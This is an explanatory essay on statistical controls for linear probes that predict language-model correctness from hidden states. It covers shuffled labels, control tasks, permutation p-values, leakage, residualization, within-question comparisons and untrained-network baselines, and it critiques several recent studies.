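When half of the training labels are "correct", probes trained on shuffled labels have an average test AUROC of exactly 0.5 over all permutations. This is because each permutation is as likely as the one with every "correct" and "incorrect" label swapped. Swapping the labels makes the probe rank the test questions in the opposite order, so if one probe gets an AUROC of 0.57, the other gets 0.43. With unequal numbers of the two labels, this symmetry is only approximate, but the average stays close to 0.5.

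This argument holds for any hidden states, as long as the training method treats the two labels alike. So an average shuffled score near 0.5 is guaranteed, and researchers can't use it to learn what the real probe relies on.

### Fitting any labels at all

A probe trained on shuffled labels can score at chance on the test questions while fitting its training questions perfectly. A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights. The probe fits 4,000 training questions perfectly if its weights solve 4,000 equations, one per question, that set $w \cdot h$ to $+1$ for "correct" and $-1$ for "incorrect". If no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for each of the $2^{4000}$ ways to label the questions.

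The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more data. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and suppose they are in general position, which means that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate, in the form given in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

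In two dimensions, a line through the origin can separate all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four. In $d$ dimensions, every labelling of $N$ points is separable when $N \le d$, and exactly half are separable when $N = 2d$. A probe with 4,096 weights could therefore fit half of all possible labellings of 8,192 questions. The constant $b$ in a logistic regression adds one more dimension.

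Real hidden states may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that this assumption usually fails for data with a lower-dimensional structure. If the 4,000 hidden states all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, the probe would in effect have 500 weights and could fit almost none of the labellings. Real hidden states probably vary a lot along some directions and only slightly along the rest. A linear probe could then fit random labels only with very large weights, which the usual weight penalty discourages.

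Either way, the extra capacity raises the training score but not the test score, so this control can't help a researcher choose between a large probe and a small one, which is what selectivity was meant to do.

### A probe that reads only the topic

Suppose a test has equal numbers of geography and wrestling questions, and the model correctly answers 80% of the geography questions and 20% of the wrestling questions. A probe detects only the topic and scores every geography question higher than every wrestling question.

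Geography is the topic of 80% of the correct answers, and wrestling is the topic of 80% of the incorrect ones. If a correct and an incorrect answer are picked at random, the chance that the correct one is about geography and the incorrect one about wrestling is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the probe ranks those pairs correctly. In another 32% of pairs, both answers have the same topic. These ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80$.

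After shuffling, about half of the labels in each topic are "correct", so the topic no longer predicts the label, and the AUROC averages 0.50. The drop from 0.80 to 0.50 means the probe passes the control, even though it only detects which of the two topics a question belongs to.

Hardly any single run gives the average AUROC of 0.50, because the two topics rarely end up with exactly equal shares of "correct" labels. After one shuffle, geography might have 51% and wrestling 49%. A probe that scores geography questions even slightly higher than wrestling questions still gets 0.80 on the real test labels. In about half of the runs wrestling comes out ahead, and the AUROC is 0.20.

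A real probe would also fit a lot of noise in its thousands of other inputs, so its shuffled scores would mostly fall between these extremes, but an unusually wide spread suggests that some strong feature of the hidden states, such as topic, is related to correctness. If the researcher permutes the test labels as well, both topics have about 50% "correct" labels in the test set too, and every run scores near 0.50.

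### Chance scores and the best layer

Shuffled scores vary even without a topic effect, because test sets are finite. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels of $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect test cases, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, this is about 0.041. It depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, which can be tiny when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

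In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave models that process both images and text a set of item cards and asked them to choose a combination that met several constraints. They trained probes to predict from the end of the prompt whether the choice would be valid. With eight cards, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got only 19 of 400 puzzles right, which left about four correct answers in each of the five test sets. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.149 for a test set like that. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the training labels ten times for each test set, they found a standard deviation of 0.148.

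With real labels, this probe's AUROC was 0.596. Averaging over five test sets reduces the standard deviation to roughly 0.066, so 0.596 is less than 1.5 standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence that the probe predicts correctness. With four cards shown as text, another model's probe reached 0.873 with real labels and 0.529 with shuffled ones, a gap far too large to be luck.

Reporting only the best layer's score inflates chance results. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 32 layers, scores them all on the same 100 correct and 100 incorrect cases, and reports the highest score. If the probes have learned nothing and their scores are independent, the highest score will average about 2.07 standard deviations above 0.5, which is 0.585. On its own, that would look like a weak but real signal. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers have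 similar hidden states and their scores are therefore not independent.

Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the layer with training data only. They split each training set again, picked the layer that did best on the inner splits, and used the outer test set once.

### What the medical study shows

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ran the shuffled-label control on four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a medical exam question with an answer, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The label is whether the supplied answer is right, so the probe is similar to one that predicts whether the model's own answer is correct, but not identical. They trained on 400 textbook-style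 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tested on 100 others in four writing styles, from textbook prose to internet slang.

With real labels, AUROC ranged from 0.710 to 0.770. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 and peaked at 0.622. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a correctness signal, "not spurious structure in the hidden states".

The 0.488 isn't directly comparable with the real-label scores, because it is an average over all layers, while the real-label scores come from the best layers, which Mishra and colleagues chose on the test questions. The best shuffled layers averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and writing style, which is about what selection alone would produce. Mishra and colleagues probed every second layer, or 13 to 17 per model, and the best of that many independent chance scores would average about 0.57 on 200 test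 cases. The 0.622 is also close to what chance would produce. It is the highest of roughly 240 scores, and the expected maximum would be about 0.615 if they all came from test sets of that size.

The gap between 0.557 and at least 0.710 is still large, so the real labels clearly matter. The gap is narrower for answers in the style of clinical notes, where the study's main results average 0.631 with real labels and the best shuffled layers averaged 0.578.

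The second half of their conclusion doesn't follow. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and *every* feature of the hidden states, including spurious ones. If the wrong answers in this dataset tended to be longer or vaguer, a probe could score well by detecting length or vagueness, and its score would still fall to chance after shuffling.

The dataset's design, rather than the shuffling, rules out topic as a shortcut. Each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe that used only the topic would score 0.50 with real labels.

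Other results in the study suggest that the probe depends on features other than medical truth. Its AUROC fell from about 0.78 to 0.56 on a second set of medical exam questions. Mishra and colleagues ruled out topic, writing style and question format as causes, and suspect that the drop came from how that dataset's wrong answers were written. One model's probe also gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer saying that a drug was *not* likely to be causing a patient's symptoms. They found this pattern in several of that probe's most confident errors, and think that the word "not" had become a sign of a wrong answer. The probes passed the shuffled-label control despite these problems.

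*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap in its reasoning but fills it with another baseline. The study trained probes to tell whether the documents supplied with a question support one answer, support none, or contradict each other. These labels describe the documents, not whether the model answers correctly. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with random ones, about the third expected from guessing. Random labels would have given that result even if the documents' wording fully explained the probes' accuracy on real labels. A classifier that used only weighted word counts gives better evidence against that explanation, since it reached just 0.356.

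### From shuffled runs to a p-value

One shuffle gives a single draw from the range of chance scores. To find out how unusual the real score is, a researcher can shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled run does at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled runs at least as good}}{1 + \text{number of shuffled runs}}$$

This permutation p-value estimates how often chance alone would match the real result. The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, which also keeps $p$ above zero. The smallest possible $p$ depends on the number of shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that 20 shuffles can't give less than 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real score has to beat all 20 for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

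A probe's real score can be well above the shuffled average even when several shuffled runs match or beat it. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests probes that diagnose patients from a model's representation of their brain recordings. For Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls, the real score was 0.860 and none of 100 shuffled runs matched it, so $p = 1/101 = 0.0099$. For Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia, the real score was 0.670 and the shuffled average was 0.517, but nine of the 100 shuffled runs scored at least 0.670, so $p = 10/101 = 0.099$.

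The shuffled runs have to repeat every step that could have produced the real score by luck. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains this for probes that try to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Each shuffled run has to retrain the probe and, if the reported score is the best over all layers, take its own best layer. In Braun's simulations with no real effect, resampling the test items while keeping the trained probe fixed gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2 to 2.5% for shuffling and retraining.

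Keeping a step fixed across shuffles can make $p$ too small. One of Braun's tests gave $p = 0.0075$ when a correction included in the score was held fixed, although that correction was a noisy estimate. Allowing for the noise raised $p$ to 0.0745.

Training a separate probe for every shuffle would require 160,000 probes for 32 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles. Braun uses ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the same matrix works for every shuffle. Once it has been computed for each layer and fold, a thousand shuffles take seconds on a laptop.

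A small p-value still doesn't show why the labels are predictable. The p-value can also depend on which labels the researcher permutes. In the geography and wrestling example, permuting only the training labels gives 0.80 in about half of the runs, so $p$ is about 0.5 and the probe's result looks like chance, although topic does predict correctness. Permuting the test labels too puts nearly every run close to 0.50, so $p$ becomes as small as the number of shuffles allows.

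### Which mistakes shuffling catches

Researchers often describe this control as a check for leakage, where information about the test labels reaches the probe during training. Braun, for example, says a pipeline that beats its baseline on random labels has a leak, usually in how it standardizes the data or builds the folds. Whether the control detects a leak depends on how the researcher shuffles the labels.

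Permuting only the training labels is a weak check because it doesn't detect leakage. By the mirror-image argument, the average score for a fixed layer is still about 0.5, whatever has leaked. If the training set contains a copy of a test question, the copy now has a random label, so recognizing it doesn't help. The check does reveal selection on the test set, because the *best* shuffled layer will score above 0.5, as it did in the medical study.

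To find other leaks, the researcher has to shuffle all the labels before any step uses them, repeat the whole procedure, and score against the shuffled test labels. Suppose a researcher selects the 50 entries of the hidden state that correlate best with correctness across the full dataset, then splits the dataset into training and test questions. The test labels have influenced the selection. If the researcher shuffles the labels before selecting, the 50 entries will happen to fit the random labels in both the training and test sets, and the score will be well above 0.5. If the researcher shuffles them after selecting, the score will be about 0.5 and the leak will go unnoticed.

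Rows from the same source item, like those that leaked across the split in Kirin's earlier versions, have to share one random label, or the control won't reveal the leak. *A Negative-Control Protocol* does this for one of its models by permuting the diagnoses among participants and applying each participant's new diagnosis to all of their recordings.

The shuffling method also determines the chance level. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses probes that predict a label at every position in a sequence. Its control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a probe can still learn which labels are common at each position. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes' accuracy stayed at about 0.242, the same as predicting from position alone, so that was the baseline for the real probe.

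A researcher can use this deliberately by shuffling the labels in a way that preserves only a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does so by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. In the two-topic example, shuffling separately within geography and within wrestling would leave their success rates at 80% and 20%. The shuffled probe would still score 0.80, the same as the real one, showing that the real probe had learned only the topic.

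## Controls that hold topic, position or question fixed

Shuffling labels within a topic tests for only one shortcut, so the researcher has to guess the shortcut in advance. This was easy in grammar probing, because a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech. When the label is whether an answer is correct, the researcher has to choose a different shortcut to test for, such as topic.

The property that a control holds fixed must recur across questions, be readable from the hidden state and be related to how often the model is right. Topic meets these conditions, as do the relation in a factual question (such as "capital of" or "spouse of") and the question's wording template. Length also meets them once the researcher groups it into bins, and position does for hidden states from a chain of thought.

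*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that mix easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then nearly the same label, so a probe can do well by detecting mentions of 2025.

Question identity is an unsuitable basis for a control task's random labels because questions rarely repeat. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, nevertheless assigns each question its own random answer letter in its control task. The study's selectivity of more than 25 points for its answer-letter probes is therefore roughly their accuracy above guessing.

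### A control for factual questions

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions about each of four relations. The model gets 90% of the capitals right, 70% of the authors, 50% of the birthplaces and 30% of the spouses.

The control labels all questions about two randomly chosen relations "correct", whatever the model answered, and all questions about the other two "incorrect". Each relation contributes 800 questions to the training set and 200 to the test set, with no country, book or person in both. The control probe has the same design and weight penalty as the real one but trains on these random labels, and its AUROC is computed against the random labels of the test questions. There are only six ways to choose two relations out of four, so it's best to run all six and average their AUROCs. A real study would ideally use many more relations.

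The control probe will probably score close to 1.0, because the hidden state almost certainly makes it easy to tell that a question asks for a capital, even when the probe has never seen the country.

As with random tags for words, the control shows only that a probe of this design could rely on the relation, not that the real probe does. Two correctness probes with the same design and the same hidden states have the same control score, even if one uses only the relation and the other uses only whether the model has recalled the fact.

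Selectivity is also hard to interpret here. A probe that uses only the relation would rank capitals above authors, authors above birthplaces and birthplaces above spouses. This ranking gives an AUROC of 0.76 on the real labels, so the probe's selectivity against a perfect control score would be -0.24. A probe that detects whether the model recalls the fact and scores 0.90 would also have negative selectivity, at -0.10. The subtraction makes more sense in part-of-speech tagging, where a word's identity largely determines its real tag as well as its random one. Here the relation fully determines the random label but only partly determines the real one.

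The 0.76 is more useful than the 1.0 because it measures how much the relation helps predict the real labels. Shuffling the real labels within each relation gives an estimate of it, because this preserves each relation's success rate. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 0.80 and one trained on the shuffled labels scores 0.76, the relation could account for most of the real probe's performance, but the real probe may have relied on other information.

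To test whether a probe detects more than a question's relation, the researcher can score it only on pairs of questions about the same relation, where the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. A probe that detects only the relation gives both questions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that detects whether the model recalled the fact can still give the correctly answered question the higher score.

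*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly restricts dates by fitting the correctness probe only on questions from before the cutoff. Fitting the probe requires both right and wrong answers, so the benchmark includes obscure facts from before the cutoff that the model is likely to have seen in training but still gets wrong.

### Position in a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by Houman Mehrafarin and Ioannis Konstas, uses such controls most thoroughly. Its probes resemble correctness probes but don't predict whether the model's own answer is right.

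Mehrafarin and Konstas give the model each question with two different prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. They save the hidden state at every token of the reasoning. Then they use activation patching to copy these states, one at a time, into the direct-answer run, where each replaces the state at the last token of the prompt in the same layer. They label a copied state "recovering" if the model then gives the right answer, and "failed" otherwise. The probe is trained to predict this label from the state.

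A state can be labelled "recovering" even if the reasoning it came from ended in a wrong answer. On one arithmetic problem, the written reasoning arrived at 80, but some of its states could lead the direct-answer run to the correct answer, 48. The label records whether a state can lead another run to the correct answer, so a high score doesn't mean the probe can detect when the model is about to make a mistake.

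The study uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. Averaged over tasks, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Earlier states recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could use position as a shortcut.

Mehrafarin and Konstas test for it with their origin control (one random label per position) and their within-position control (real labels shuffled among states at the same position). The mean AUROCs over the 25 tasks were:

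| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Mean selectivity against the within-position shuffle was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Against the origin control, it was 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen. Position explains only a small part of the average score by either measure.

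The two controls can give very different scores on the same task. When Qwen had to track three objects as people swapped them, the origin control scored 0.711 but the within-position control scored only 0.532, so a probe could read position quite well, but position was nearly useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. On multistep arithmetic with Llama, the within-position control scored 0.699 and the real probe 0.879, so position alone could account for about half of the real probe's improvement over guessing. The weakest real probe, Qwen's on causal judgement questions, scored 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

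Neither control holds the question fixed. Some questions may have recovering states nearly everywhere and others hardly any. A probe that recognized the easier questions would beat both controls, because the within-position shuffle mixes labels between questions and the AUROC pools states from all of a task's questions. Comparing states from the same question would test whether the probe does more than recognize easier questions. The data would allow this comparison, since about 96% of the questions have both recovering and non-recovering states.

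Some indirect evidence suggests that the probes learned more than which questions in a task are easy. Probes trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen, while the within-position control probes scored 0.518 and 0.507 in the same transfer test. However, a probe that detected a general sign of an easy question would also transfer to other tasks.

### Keeping groups apart

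A researcher can keep each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, instead of measuring what a probe could learn about the group. What the probe learns about a group in training then doesn't help it on the test set. A group might be one question with all its sampled answers, or all the examples of one relation.

Splitting by question prevents leakage, which inflated Kirin's early results but can also lower scores. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses a dataset of paired rows that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A random split often puts one row of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then predicts the training row's label for the test row, which is wrong. At layer 8 the accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, and splitting by pair raised it to 0.56. A researcher who chose a layer by its accuracy on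 the random split could easily have chosen a poor one.

Splitting the data by problem sometimes barely changes a probe's AUROC. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that keeping all variants of a problem together changed AUROC by at most 0.003 for five models. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on the reasoning of two Qwen3 models. When they split the data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training set, but AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model moved only from 0.814 to 0.8165. Even so, a stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the rest of the analysis is stable.

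They also measured whether the probe was more likely to classify a wrong attempt as correct when a single step had made it unrecoverable than when the model could still have recovered. With other variables held fixed, the difference for the same model was 3.7 percentage points when they split the data by problem and 8.5 when they split it by attempt. Only the 8.5-point difference would have exceeded their preset threshold of 8 points.

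Holding out whole relations is a stricter test, because a probe trained on questions about capitals and authors can't have memorized how often the model is right about spouses. The probe can still use anything that recurs across relations, such as the fame of the person or place in the question. A failure on the held-out relations is also ambiguous, because the signal for correctness may lie along a different direction for each kind of question, as it seems to for trivia and maths.

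### Does a clean split make control tasks unnecessary?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that the way they split their data makes a control task unnecessary. They study why language models miscount letters, and train linear probes to predict from a hidden state how many times a given letter occurs in a word. No word appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe that had only memorized the counts for its training words would score at chance on the test words.

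They also argue that a letter count depends on spelling, which a token's ID number doesn't reveal. When a word consists of several tokens, the count depends on their combination, and the combinations in the test set are new. Their probe is a single linear layer with no constant term, which limits how much it can memorize.

They are right that the usual control would be uninformative here. The training and test sets share no words, so assigning each word a random label would put every probe at chance. But the split is not enough to establish their conclusion that the results "reflect genuine representation content rather than superficial memorization".

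New words share features with the words the probe was trained on. Long words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that read only length would probably beat chance. Different words can also end in the same token, such as "tion", and in the word-level test the probe reads the state at the word's final token. One control that does apply would be to give each final token a random count and test the probe on new words with the same endings. In another of their tests, the probe counts letters within single tokens, and no token appears in both the training and test sets. This stops the probe from relying on shared endings, but not on length. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, though simple, still got 71% of their random tags right.

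The letter-counting result could still be right, because a word's length is only a rough guide to how many times "i" occurs in it. A baseline that used only length would show how much of the result length can explain.

Correctness probes are nearly always tested on new questions, but they still need control tasks because a probe can do well on new questions by recognizing their topic. A clean split between training and test data only rules out memorizing the unit it separates, such as individual questions.

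### Regressing out a nuisance variable

Some suspected shortcuts, such as prompt length, are numbers with no natural groups. A researcher can try to subtract their influence instead, which is called residualization. For each entry $h_d$ of the hidden state, an ordinary regression on the training data predicts the entry from the nuisance variable $z$, and the probe receives only what the regression fails to predict:

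$$\tilde{h}_d = h_d - (\hat{\alpha}_d + \hat{\beta}_d z)$$

If an entry rises steadily with prompt length, the subtraction removes that trend. The researcher then trains a new probe on the residuals and checks how much of the original AUROC remains.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote code for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a logistic regression on prompt length alone. With length regressed out, the probe still scored 0.842, so it measures more than prompt length.

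Even after the effect of prompt length is subtracted from the activations, the probe may still be measuring other properties of the task. Length is a crude proxy for difficulty, and the type of algorithm a task requires is probably a better one. The subtraction also removes only the linear effect of length. If the model did best on prompts of medium length, an activation entry that tracked the *square* of the length could remain and still reveal which prompts those were.

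Subhnil and colleagues removed more variables, and did so from the probe's output instead of the hidden states. They regressed the probe's log odds on the length of the reasoning, the problem's difficulty and source, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger one. The two procedures can give different results because adjusting the output tests the existing probe without those variables, while adjusting the hidden states and retraining allows the probe to learn to use other information in them.

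In Lu's study, correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong. One possible reason was that the model had assigned those wrong answers higher probability. To check this, Lu also regressed each answer's log-probability and token count out of the scores. All 16 estimates of the effect, and their intervals, stayed above zero. Lu refitted the regression in every resampling of the data, so the intervals include its uncertainty.

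Residualization can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was doing deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, chance for three classes, after they regressed out the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that format explains all of the separation. But the questions for each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so regressing out the dataset also removes any linear difference between the types of reasoning.

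Each dataset in this test contains one type of reasoning, and each type appears in only one dataset, so regressing out the dataset subtracts each type's average hidden state. A linear probe then has almost nothing left to separate the types with, even if the model really does have three ways of reasoning. The conclusion drawn from the test may well be right, but the test couldn't have come out any other way. The test would be more informative if each dataset contained several types of reasoning.

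Correctness probes have a milder form of this problem. Longer or harder questions often cause the model to fail, and a model that represents its own uncertainty should represent more of it on those questions. Regressing out difficulty removes that signal along with the shortcut, so a drop in AUROC is hard to interpret. If the score stays high, like the 0.842 on code, that is fairly good evidence that the particular variable removed does not explain it.

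### Comparing two answers to the same question

The tightest control is to hold the question itself fixed. The researcher samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The score is how often the probe ranks a right answer above a wrong one *to the same question*:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{n_q^{+}\, n_q^{-}} \sum_{i \in q^{+}} \sum_{j \in q^{-}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

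Here $Q$ is the set of remaining questions, $q^{+}$ and $q^{-}$ are a right and a wrong answer to question $q$, $n_q^{+}$ and $n_q^{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $s$ is the probe's score. Ties count as half. Both answers in every pair have the same topic, relation, template, fame and difficulty, so a probe that reads only those properties gets exactly 0.5, and the researcher doesn't have to guess which of them was the shortcut.

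*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) applies this to diffusion language models that write code. These models fill in a sequence of masked positions over several steps instead of writing from left to right. An attempt counts as correct if it passes the available unit tests. The hidden state is averaged over the program's tokens, and the probe is the difference between the average states of passing and failing attempts.

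In their main comparisons, Miglani and colleagues also subtract each problem's average state before fitting the probe. Without this step, a problem with four passing attempts would pull the "passing" average towards its own topic. They also keep all attempts at a problem in the same fold.

For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty that needs no probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the program's log-probability scored 0.703. So the hidden states carry a signal that problem difficulty can't explain, but the probe has no consistent advantage over confidence measures taken directly from the model's output.

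Code style can still vary when the problem is held fixed, and failing programs might look messier. To test this, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared the changed programs that passed with those that failed. DiffuCoder's probe still scored 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another, so style is unlikely to explain the whole signal.

The DiffuCoder comparison began with 120 problems and five attempts at each, but only 19 problems had both passing and failing attempts. This kind of comparison always excludes problems that a model solves every time or never, so its results apply only to borderline cases. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they report, and didn't retrain the probes when they permuted the labels. They compare point estimates and don't claim statistical significance, which seems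 right with 19 problems.

Their probes read a finished program, so they may be evaluating an existing answer rather than predicting whether a future one will be correct. Kirin ran the comparison earlier in the response, on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 for a baseline of token log-probabilities and simple facts about the question. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, with an interval that included zero.

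When the two responses in each pair answered the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Facts about the question can't distinguish two responses to it, so the baseline had only the log-probabilities to use. Comparing responses across questions had made it hard to see a signal that didn't come from difficulty.

But that signal was also visible in the text. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the same 48 tokens got 75% of the pairs right. The probe's accuracy also depended on which response would settle on an answer sooner. In most pairs it was the wrong one, and the probe got 76% of those right, compared with 52% of the other pairs. Kirin suggests that the model may be moving quickly towards a wrong answer, which a reader could notice from the text. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs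 correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

This design can't test a probe that reads the hidden state before the model starts to answer. At the last token of the question, that state is the same for every answer the model samples, so every pair is a tie and the score is 0.5 however good the probe is. Kirin could compare responses only because the model had already written 48 tokens of each.

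Forecasting probes like those of Cencerrado and colleagues can't be tested with the question held fixed. The closest substitute is to compare different questions about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries. That removes the relation as a shortcut, but one country may be much better known than the other.

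## Probes on untrained networks

For the untrained-network baseline, a researcher runs the same inputs through a network with the same architecture but random weights, saves the hidden state at the same layer and token position, and trains the same kind of probe on it. This changes the hidden states and keeps the labels, whereas control tasks and shuffled labels do the reverse. For a correctness probe, the labels still record whether the *trained* model answered correctly, because a network with random weights produces only gibberish.

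Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on the trained model and 0.74 on the random network. Guessing gives 0.50, so 0.24 of the 0.30 improvement over guessing is available without anything the model learned. The probe on the trained model may still reach its score in a different way, but only the remaining 0.06 supports the claim that training gave the model a useful signal.

### Why random networks score well

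A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. An untrained network assigns each token in its vocabulary a random vector, which stays the same every time the token occurs. Two random vectors with 500 entries are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that typically differs from zero by about 0.045. A probe can therefore easily tell "dog" from "cat", even though nothing in the vectors relates to animals. This lets it memorize a label for each word, as it can in a control task.

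The layers above add information about nearby words. For example, "can" is a noun in "the can" and a verb in "we can". Even with random weights, the hidden state at "can" depends on the word before it, so a probe can learn that "can" is a noun after "the". Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so the token's own vector carries through to the top layer. With small random weights, attention averages roughly evenly over the tokens so far, so the state also contains an imprecise record of the earlier words.

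Nikolaou and colleagues prove that random weights almost never give two different prompts the same last-token state. The squared distance between the two states is a very smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts is therefore enough to prove the result. If the prompts differ before their last token, one such setting makes an attention head copy the first token where they differ.

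In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give evidence that consistent word vectors matter. They studied sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a combination of a few dozen features out of many thousands. A language model described each feature in words, and they measured how well a model could use the description to recognize tokens that activate the feature. For Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, scores were similar for the trained network and several randomized versions.

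The scores fell close to chance only when each occurrence of a token, such as "dog", got a new random vector. This version kept the trained weights everywhere else, but it did worse than networks with random layers and consistent token vectors. The features from the randomized networks also tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those from the trained network responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

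### Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs

Researchers usually cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, for this baseline. Zhang and Bowman cite an earlier study by Alexis Conneau and colleagues in which untrained networks beat many trained ones at several tasks. Reservoir computing, an older practice, also leaves a recurrent network random on purpose and trains only a classifier on top of it.

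Zhang and Bowman compared trained and untrained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. They trained some on four tasks (language modelling, translation, predicting a neighbouring sentence, and reproducing the input) and left others with random weights drawn uniformly between -0.1 and 0.1. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted either a word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag (1,327 tags). A supertag describes how the word combines with its neighbours, so it depends much more on the rest of the sentence than part of speech does.

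The table gives accuracy in percent for each network's best layer. The "most frequent tag" baseline uses no network and assigns each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data.

| Task and share of probe training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
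| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the training labels, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best trained model on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points on supertagging. With 1% of the labels, the gaps grew to 15 and 22 points, respectively, and the untrained LSTM no longer beat the most-frequent-tag baseline. Random variation in the initial weights doesn't explain these gaps, because two untrained LSTMs never differed by more than 1.1 points on the same test.

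Memorization would produce this pattern. On random vectors, a probe has to learn the tags of each word and each combination of words separately, which takes many labelled examples. A trained model probably gives similar words similar hidden states, so a few labelled nouns help the probe tag many others.

Zhang and Bowman tested the explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any trained one. This result supports their case much more strongly than the 3-point gap does. If the trained models' tagging scores came only from memorized word combinations, the untrained LSTM should have scored higher on tagging, because neighbouring words are easier to recover from its hidden states. It scored lower, so the trained states must contain something else that the probe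 uses.

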